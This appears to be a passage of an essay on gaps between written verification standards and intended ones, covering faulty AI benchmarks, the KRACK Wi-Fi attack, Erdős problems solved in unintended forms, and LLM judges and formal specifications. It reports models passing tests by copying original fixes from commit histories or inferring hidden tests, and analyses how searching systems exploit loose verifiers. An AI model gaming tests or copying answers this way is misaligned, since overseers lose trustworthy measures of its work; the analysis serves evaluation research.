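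Three experts had independently reviewed each of the 500 problems to remove such faults before OpenAI released the set in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent.

Epoch AI had the same experience with FrontierMath, its set of 350 very hard mathematics problems. A program compares a model's answer with a stored one. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI said a second review of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced that Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set.

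When the stored answer is wrong, the grading program rejects every correct answer. It can also accept a wrong answer, but only from someone who makes the same mistake, and Epoch AI designed the FrontierMath problems so that a guess has less than a 1 per cent chance of being right. Most of the errors should therefore have lowered scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch AI's finding that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly the same.

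Wrong rejections become easier to find as systems improve. Suppose 16 per cent of the problems in a set reject every right answer. A model that can solve half of the sound problems fails 58 per cent of the set, and 28 per cent of its failures are on faulty problems. If it can solve 95 per cent of the sound problems, it fails only 20 per cent of the set, and 79 per cent of those failures are on faulty problems. Anyone who investigates them will soon discover that the tests are wrong. OpenAI began its audit by investigating such failures, after the best score had risen by only six percentage points in six months.

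But an audit of failures can't find tests that are too loose, because a loose test turns a failure into a success.

### Wrong acceptances

A wrong acceptance can last for years because nobody has a reason to look into it. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the network to agree on a new key for encrypting their traffic. Vanhoef's slides for *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) list two proofs about this system, one that the key stays secret and one that the encryption protocol is secure. His slides for the Wi-Fi Alliance (2017) date the first proof to 2005.

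The encryption turns the key and a counter into a stream of bits, and flips each bit of the message where the stream has a 1. The counter must never repeat with the same key. Suppose it does, and two messages are both encrypted with the stream 0110. The message 1010 becomes 1100, and the message 0011 becomes 0101. An eavesdropper who knows the first message can compare 1010 with 1100, work out that the stream is 0110, and use it to read the second message without learning the key.

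In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to make the counter repeat. If the network doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third. The device then reinstalls the key it is already using and resets the counter. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

Both proofs were still valid. The key had stayed secret, and the encryption's security depended on a counter that doesn't repeat. But users wanted to stop anyone nearby from reading their traffic, which also requires that a device never reinstall a key that is in use. Neither specification included this condition. The handshake was 14 years old when Vanhoef and Piessens found the problem. Vanhoef recalls in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (2017) that someone at his doctoral defence in July 2016 asked whether he was sure the system he recommended was secure. He had thought so, because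 it had a proof and nobody had broken it.

Proofs about software can have similar gaps at the boundaries of what they cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems (systems that run on several cooperating computers) with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers.

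None of the 16 bugs was in the distributed protocols (the rules by which the computers cooperate), although the researchers spent more than eight months looking there. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes their finding that the bugs were in the specification, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system.

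This result is evidence both for and against verification. The proofs had apparently removed the bugs from the part they covered, which is also the hardest part to get right by testing. The remaining bugs were in places where the proofs relied on someone's description of what the system should do or how the rest of the computer behaves. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a specification can promise too little or too much, and asks whether it should guarantee that the system carries out each request at most once. For example, if a customer's computer sends a payment request twice because the first reply got lost, a system whose specification lacks this guarantee might pay twice and still meet the specification.

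Tests for AI-written code can also be too loose. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' reports judged 200 of the tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review counted 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

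Most of these faults again lead to wrong rejections, but this audit also covered tests that pass incomplete work. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1 per cent of all tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4 per cent (about 69). The two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other. When a test is too strict, people have a failed attempt to examine, but to see that a test is too loose, somebody has to think of a wrong program that would pass it.

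The scores on SWE-bench Pro also show that models can pass broken tasks. In eight months, the best score rose from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score 70 per cent, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have benefited from loose tests, guessed what the tests required, or already known the answers.

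### Problems that were easier than intended

A program can check a mathematical proof with very little risk of error, so mistakes in the statement of the theorem matter more. Many recent examples come from the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. Erdős stated some unclearly, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

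Problem 124 starts with some whole numbers of at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7, and a list of their powers. It asks whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of different entries on the list, assuming that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each starting number d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

The answer is easy if the list includes the zeroth powers, which are all 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the list then begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of entries if each entry is at most one more than the sum of those before it. This condition always holds here. The powers of d that are smaller than an entry x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the powers of all the chosen numbers add up to at least x − 1. Without the 1s, the list begins 3, 4, 7 and the criterion fails at the first entry.

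On a Friday night in November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave several open problems to Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, and went to bed. He recounts in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that he woke to an email saying Aristotle had solved Problem 124. The proof was correct, and the program that checked it worked correctly, but the problem had been published in two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Erdős and three colleagues posed the harder version in 1996. The easier version appeared in two collections of his problems published in 1997, shortly after his death.

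Mathematicians discussed the result in Nguyễn's (2025) thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions and the AI had solved the easier one. He thought Erdős might have written the wrong version by mistake, but called this speculation. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, says that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis and nobody noticed until Alexeev used Aristotle. The gap had lasted 28 years, partly because few people had tried the problem, and Bloom hadn't seriously tried it himself.

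Alexeev describes two other kinds of mistake. One is a slip in the formal version. Somebody formalising Problem 480 wrote that m isn't zero when they meant n, and Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on the slip. The other is leaving out a condition that mathematicians take for granted. Problem 56 already had a counterexample from 1994, with a parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise it, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with numbers as small as 2, because the written conjecture lacked such a condition.

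Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often this happens. They ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier picked out 212 answers as possibly correct, and people were able to mark 200 of them definitely right or wrong:

| Verdict | Answers |
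|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

If the statements had been formalised as Aletheia interpreted them, a perfect proof checker would have accepted all 63 correct proofs, even though 50 of them didn't solve the intended problems. Erdős or the website had left a condition out of some problem statements. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions. The specification gap therefore sometimes came from Aletheia lacking background that human readers shared.

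Checking the proofs took less time than deciding which problem each one had solved and whether somebody had already published a solution. Aletheia gave a correct, nontrivial solution to Problem 75 as stated on the website, which had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Only outside experts knew that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he had stated it correctly in two others.

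### Why searching makes a fixed gap matter more

Suppose a verifier's specification never changes, and 1 per cent of the outputs it accepts are wrong. A system that submits the first accepted output it finds will be wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the system instead collects n accepted outputs and submits a wrong one whenever there is one, it will be right only if all n are right. The chance of a wrong submission is therefore 1 − 0.99^n. The table gives this chance for an error rate of 1 per cent and for two lower rates.

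| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 10 accepted outputs | 100 accepted outputs | 1,000 accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Making the gap between the written standard and the correct one ten times smaller protects the overseer only until the system searches ten times as much. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below 5 per cent with 1,000 accepted outputs, no more than about one accepted output in 19,500 can be wrong.

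The calculation makes two strong assumptions: that the outputs are independent, and that every further output has the same chance of being wrong. If the wrong outputs all come from tasks with loose tests, searching longer on the other tasks will find none. If the engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro found every loose test, at most about 9 per cent of its tasks could yield wrong outputs, however long the system searched.

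The other assumption is that the system can tell wrong outputs from right ones and prefers the wrong ones. A system that chose at random among its accepted outputs would still be wrong 1 per cent of the time, even with a thousand to choose from. But a system could favour wrong outputs without bad intentions, because they may be easier to produce. For example, a program that handles only the tested cases is easier to write than one that handles every case. If the system is also rewarded for speed, it will tend to choose the easier program.

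Searching makes wrong rejections less of a problem. If a strict test passes only one in five good solutions, a system that submits ten different good solutions has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Because more searching also makes a standard that is too loose more dangerous, this is another reason to choose a strict standard when doing nothing is safe.

The Erdős problems show how large the effect can be even without a preference for wrong answers. Aletheia's 50 correct but unintended solutions came from about 7 per cent of the 700 problems, but they made up 79 per cent of its correct solutions. Most of the intended problems were too hard for it, so it mostly solved problems that somebody had misstated or that it had misread. This share could fall as AI systems improve and solve more of the intended problems, but it is likely to stay high wherever people give a system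 work at the limit of its ability.

In programming tests, a model can also meet a flawed standard because it has information about the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had passed 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description never clearly asked for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have added this parameter, and that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for at least some tasks.

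SWE-bench Pro had a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past code changes. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, says that more than half of the apparent successes may come from retrieving answers, but this figure is second-hand and the least well supported of these.

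A copied fix can be excellent code, and accepting it is wrong only because the benchmark's designers wanted to know what a model could work out for itself. Better tests wouldn't solve this problem, because tests can't distinguish a copied fix from an original one with the same text. The overseer would have to hide the commit history or examine how the model found its answer.

These findings show that capable AI systems find ways to pass tests that the tests' designers didn't intend, and do so often enough to change the scores. But the findings don't measure how often AI systems choose bad work when they could have produced good work.

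### Whether people find the gaps in time

People have repaired many of these gaps. Bloom's website now has a corrected version of Problem 124. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath within about a month of announcing the errors, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Supporters of checking can reply that every standard starts with mistakes and improves as people use it. After the seL4 team revised its specification hundreds of times, the kernel's verified code went more than 15 years without a reported functional defect.

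AI systems also help correct faulty standards. An AI-assisted review found the errors in FrontierMath after two rounds of human review had missed most of them. OpenAI says better models have made faulty tests easier to detect, and Alexeev says tools like Aristotle can help find all three kinds of mistake he describes. AlphaProof, another AI system for mathematics, has often found counterexamples that led people to change the statement of a problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of statements written for the proof assistant Lean, proposes automatic checks for common defects so that experts can concentrate on the rest. Searching for shortcuts that pass a standard is therefore also one of the best ways to test it before anybody relies on it.

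But repairs can have gaps of their own. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new versions of their Wi-Fi attack that got past the countermeasures they had proposed. They proposed better ones, and other researchers then built a formal model in which an attacker can exploit a repeated counter. The model reproduces the attacks when the countermeasures are left out, and the researchers used it to prove that the keys stay secret when they are included. In software testing, SWE-bench Verified was a repair of an earlier benchmark, and SWE-bench Pro was an attempt to improve on SWE-bench Verified, but about three in ten of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were still broken.

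People also need to know what to repair. Epoch AI has released a set of 68 open Erdős problems with a proof checker designed to withstand submissions that try to cheat. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), whether an accepted proof is sound depends on Lean's small trusted core, not on separate checking code for each problem. The problem statements can still be wrong. Fifty came from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection, and an AI system formalised the other 18. Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors and is seeking experts to review them. For another problem, Tao noted that Alexeev had written the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Because a person had taken responsibility for the statement, a machine could supply the proof.

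A standard's good record with one system also gives little assurance about a later system that searches harder for wrong outputs the standard accepts. Suppose an overseer examines 1,000 accepted outputs and finds them all good. The true share of wrong outputs could still be 0.3 per cent, because at that rate 1,000 good ones in a row would occur about 5 per cent of the time. Under the assumptions of the table, a system that searches through 1,000 accepted outputs for a wrong one would then succeed 95 per cent of the time.

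Learning from failures also works only when the first failure is tolerable. Problem 124 hurt nobody, and a wrong benchmark score is easy to correct, but two people died at Warsaw. If a single wrong acceptance could be catastrophic, the overseer has to find the gap in the standard before using it, for instance by testing it on deliberately wrong examples.

Even when the first failure is tolerable, someone who knows the intended standard has to look at the accepted work. Mathematicians examined Aristotle's proof because an AI solution to an Erdős problem was news. Most accepted work gets no such attention. If a company uses an AI system's code as soon as it passes the tests, or a developer trains a system on every success without checking any, one wrong acceptance can lead to more before anyone learns the test is faulty.

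## Whether a capable machine can supply the standard itself

People don't have time to look at most of the work they accept. A capable machine can check that work, perhaps without anyone stating the standard. Language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about what people want, what good programs do and how doctors treat patients. As models improve, overseers may have less to specify.

This would partly work for the bank. A verifier that knows only that the rule is an upper limit needs 3.17 bits to identify which of the nine possible limits is correct. A model that knows a lot about lending might work out that a sensible bank of this kind would choose 3, 4 or 5, which leaves 1.58 bits. But if sensible banks choose all three equally often, learning more about lending won't reveal which limit these directors chose. The model would have to ask them or study their past decisions.

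The uncertainty about other standards splits in the same way. Suppose a standard P* consists of a general part G, which follows from common knowledge, and the overseer's own choices C. If K is what the verifier already knows, then

H(P* given K) = H(G given K) + H(C given G and K)

A model that knows more about the world can bring the first term close to zero, but the second term falls only if the model learns something about this particular overseer.

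### Better judges and better-informed judges

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a better judge can make up for missing information. They had the same AI judge assess the same work twice, once with the material the work had to be consistent with and once without it. Their seven public datasets cover news summaries, translations, answers to questions, arithmetic and other tasks.

The clearest figures come from one dataset, in which people had already marked whether a source document supports each claim. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scored only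 slightly higher without the document.

A judge can recognise some false claims from general knowledge, so a much stronger judge might score higher without the document. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three similar scores don't establish a limit. The source material also helped much less on some tasks, such as summaries of long documents, where it raised the score only from 0.689 to 0.700.

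General knowledge made more difference when AI systems had to answer factual questions themselves. Without any background material, the weaker of two systems answered 32 per cent correctly and the stronger one 45 per cent. With all the material, they answered 93 and 95 per cent correctly. The stronger system's extra knowledge therefore added 13 percentage points when neither had the material, while the material added at least 50 points for each system.

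A judge's own knowledge can also mislead it. When a judge saw only the answers to factual questions, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the correct ones, but this rose to 54 per cent when it also saw the questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and use that as the standard. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

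All three researchers work for the company Hosho. They recorded their predictions before running most of the tests, but only in a private repository, so outsiders can't check the dates. Of the 81 predictions they tested, counting each clause separately, 32 met their preset threshold and 50 went in the expected direction. Since most of the numerical predictions from Ashby's theory failed, the measurements support informing the judge more than they support the theory.

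In most of these tests, the judge lacked a fact, such as what a document said, but already knew the standard, which was that the work should agree with its source. To test whether a judge can supply a standard, the researchers had to hide the requirements from the judge.

### Revising work for a judge that doesn't know the requirements

Kumar and colleagues did this with a dataset of instructions that contain requirements a program can check, such as length, capital letters or keywords. Two fairly small language models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in all. An AI judge then reported faults, the model that wrote each response revised it, and the program counted how many requirements the new version met.

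| What the model received before revising | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reports from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Reports from a judge that also saw the user's instruction | 88% |
| A perfect list of the faults | 90% |

The original responses already met 84 per cent of the requirements, so following the uninformed judge's reports made them worse. Models that did so fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331. For example, a judge that doesn't know the user asked for lower case may report missing capitals as mistakes. The models broke the other 146 while changing something else. In a test with 300 of the responses, repeating the process three times lowered the share of requirements met from 85 per cent to 68.

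Models that were told only to revise still had the user's instruction, which was the standard they could check their work against. The uninformed judge's reports led models away from that standard.

A judge that sees only the response is an extreme case, because most judges at least know what the user asked about. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a further test in which the judge saw the user's request with the requirements removed. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points, whereas it rose by 6 when the models were told only to revise the same responses. A judge may know a lot about writing but not know that this user wants exactly three paragraphs. Of all their experiments, this one comes closest to testing an overseer's own choices.

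The judge's capability mattered more once it had the information. Given the user's instruction, a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, raised the share of requirements met by 7 points. It also improved answers to factual questions by 16 points and arithmetic by 6. With the same information, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the factual answers by only 1 point and made the arithmetic 2 points worse. Without the information, both judges made the work worse on all three tasks, although the loss in arithmetic was small enough to be due to chance.

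### How much of a standard a judge needs

Kumar and colleagues also varied how many of a response's requirements the judge saw. These are the changes in the share of requirements met after one revision.

| Requirements shown to the judge | Change in the share met |
|---|---|
| None | −0.120 |
| 63% | +0.042 |
| All | +0.048 |

Showing the judge 63 per cent of the requirements produced 96 per cent of the improvement from showing it all of them. This suggests that an incomplete standard can prevent most of the harm an uninformed judge does. Perhaps the judge can infer from even a partial list what kind of thing to check, so it invents fewer requirements of its own.

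These results don't show that two thirds of a standard is nearly enough. The models revising the responses had the user's full instruction, so they could meet requirements the judge wasn't given. When told only to revise, they gained 0.059, more than they did with a judge that had every requirement. Responses in the full dataset also have only about 1.5 requirements each, so a judge given part of the list may often have had every requirement for a given response. The figures also come from a single run with 300 responses.

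The missing requirements were also chosen at random. If an AI system searches for work that will pass, it is most likely to violate the requirements missing from the standard. A bank could check its loans against two thirds of its lending rules and still lose all its money on loans that break the other third.

The judge needs only the parts of a source that affect its verdict. In another test, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three sentences of a source closest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the text. It found 91 per cent of the errors, compared with 93 per cent with the whole source, and raised slightly more false alarms. This fits the adequacy condition, which allows a summary to leave out anything that makes no difference to any verdict.

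An overseer can instead define the standard with a single good example, but only when there is one acceptable answer. On factual questions, a judge given the right answer scored 0.919, compared with 0.852 for one given the background material. But for news summaries, adding a good summary written by a person lowered the judge's score from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge wrongly flagged many more correct sentences, probably because they weren't in the example.

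### Models that write formal specifications

Programming benchmarks test more directly whether a model can write down a standard. The model receives a plain description of a task and writes a formal specification for it, and the benchmark needs a way to check whether the specification is right.

According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), most existing work in program verification checks whether a given program satisfies the specification. A specification that accepts every program would pass this check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) uses 1,403 human-written programs, some correct and some incorrect, to also test whether a specification rejects the incorrect ones.

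*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 short tasks. Each task has a hidden specification written by a person, and the model has to write its own specification and prove that the two are equivalent. For a program that adds x and y, the hidden specification says that the result minus x minus y is 0, so a model that writes "the result is x + y" has to prove that this means the same thing. Each hidden specification took people about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review.

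*VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 problems, also compares the model's specification with an existing one. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that VERINA first tries an AI prover, which rarely settles the comparison, and then relies on tests.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs and tests to check the specifications a model writes for 1,006 problems from programming competitions. An AI system tries to prove that the model's conditions on a program's input are equivalent to the reference conditions. A program checks that the conditions on the output accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, with a median of about 2,600 wrong outputs per problem. Human experts make the comparison when the automatic methods don't work.

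These are the scores of four of the ten models tested. For the proof score, the model receives the correct specification and a working program, and only has to prove that the program meets the specification.

| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6% | 94.1% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
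| Qwen 3.6 | 0.4% | 82.5% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 must have written a working program but a wrong specification for at least 40 per cent of the problems. A model that can write a working program has usually interpreted the problem correctly, so many of the wrong specifications probably come from difficulty with the formal language. The models also wrote worse programs when they received a correct formal specification instead of the description, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.5 to 77.4 per cent. Xie and colleagues suggest that models have been trained on far fewer formal specifications than ordinary programming problems.

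Proofs have the lowest scores here, but they may be easier to improve, because the verifier reports errors that the model can correct. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 14.5 per cent after one round of corrections and 48.5 per cent after ten. A model gets no similar feedback when its specification isn't what the user meant, unless somebody supplies the answer or a test.

Proof scores are also much higher in some languages. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models finished specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 27 per cent in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus (the language *VeriContest* uses) and 82 per cent in Dafny. Adding a plain-language description made no significant difference, as one would expect if the specifications already contained what the models needed.

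### When the models did better than the reference

Scores on these tests have risen quickly. Deng, Zhong and colleagues found in *VerifyThisBench* (2025) that even leading models such as o3-mini completed the specification, code and proof for less than 4 per cent of tasks. In the original *CLEVER* tests, no system completed all three for more than one of the 161 tasks, or matched more than three of the hidden specifications.

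Sosso and colleagues repeated the *CLEVER* tests with three AI agents that could use tools and check their work as they went. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 59 tasks and matched 67 of the hidden specifications. It judged its specifications valid for 159 tasks, including 92 where they didn't match the hidden ones.

Most of that difference came from mistakes in the hidden specifications. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161, and *CLEVER*'s creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 cases, the specification's writers had made a slip in the formal language, such as writing "A and B" when they meant "if A, then B". The agent's own mistakes were rarer and were mostly omitted requirements. The figure of 159 depends on the agent's judgement, though the researchers looked through its work and found its reasoning reliable.

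For tasks like these, a machine can write down the standard at least as reliably as the people who wrote the benchmark. The agents were almost as reliable at writing programs and proving them correct. Excluding tasks with a faulty reference or another defect, the agent built on Claude succeeded in 90 per cent of cases and the one built on GPT-5.4 in 92 per cent. But these are short exercises from a well-known collection that the models may have been trained on, and the description usually states what the user wants. The benchmarks therefore mainly test whether a model can translate a standard that someone has already described, rather than supply one itself.

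### Machine-written grading criteria

Medical questions test this better because patients rarely say what a good answer should contain. A model that writes grading criteria for the answers has to draw on its own knowledge of medicine.

*RubricRAG* (2026) finds that the criteria models write still fall short of the criteria people write. The models did consistently better when they could see the criteria for similar questions, so part of what they lacked was information about how these particular experts judge answers. A few examples could supply some of it.

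*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tests machine-written criteria by changing the answers they are used to score. Three models, including Claude Opus 5, wrote criteria for conversations in HealthBench, for which physicians had already written their own. The researchers then altered answers to meet more of a model's criteria and checked whether they also met more of the physicians' criteria. For all three models, the answers improved little by the physicians' criteria. For Qwen3.8-27B they did not improve at all, even though its criteria overlapped moderately with the physicians' and scores from the two sets of criteria were correlated.

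Scores can agree in this way without measuring the same thing. Suppose a physician grades answers about a fever on whether they say when to go to hospital, and the machine grades them on whether they recommend drinking water. Careful answers tend to include both and careless answers neither, so the two scores rise and fall together. But adding advice about water to a careless answer improves only the machine's score, so a system trained on the machine's criteria would learn to mention water.

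Answers altered to fail the machine's criteria also tended to lose points from the physicians, and these losses carried over much better than improvements did. This supports the idea that ruling out bad work takes less information than defining good work. It also suggests using machine-written criteria to reject answers rather than to train a system to improve them.

Neither study shows that the physicians were right whenever the two sets of criteria differed. Some differences may be medical mistakes by the model, while others may be reasonable choices, since two good doctors could stress different things in the same answer. More medical knowledge would correct the mistakes, but it wouldn't be enough to predict which of two reasonable answers a particular physician prefers.

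### Choices that a description leaves open

The *CLEVER* audit separates mistakes from choices. Of the 80 tasks with a sound reference, the agent built on Claude matched 65 and failed outright on two. For the other 13, or 16 per cent, its specification was a reasonable reading of the description but not the one the author had chosen. The differences mostly concerned unusual inputs. For example, a description might not specify what a program should do with an empty list.

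A better model would have the same difficulty. Suppose two companies send it the same description, but one wants the program to return 0 for an empty list and the other wants an error message. With no other information, the model has to give both companies the same specification, so one of them will get the wrong program. None of these benchmarks includes such a pair, although one would directly test whether a machine can supply an overseer's own choices.

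A capable machine can still help by detecting that there is a choice to make. Sosso and colleagues recommend having an AI judge look for different readings of a description until only one remains. In ordinary use, the overseer could pick from a list of readings, as the Queen picked her stamp. The overseer may never have thought of the question before seeing the list.

However, the list has to include the right reading. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every acceptable reading of the tasks it had failed to match in the previous round, with up to four specifications per task. Of these tasks, 24 had a sound reference, and the list included the author's reading for only nine of them.
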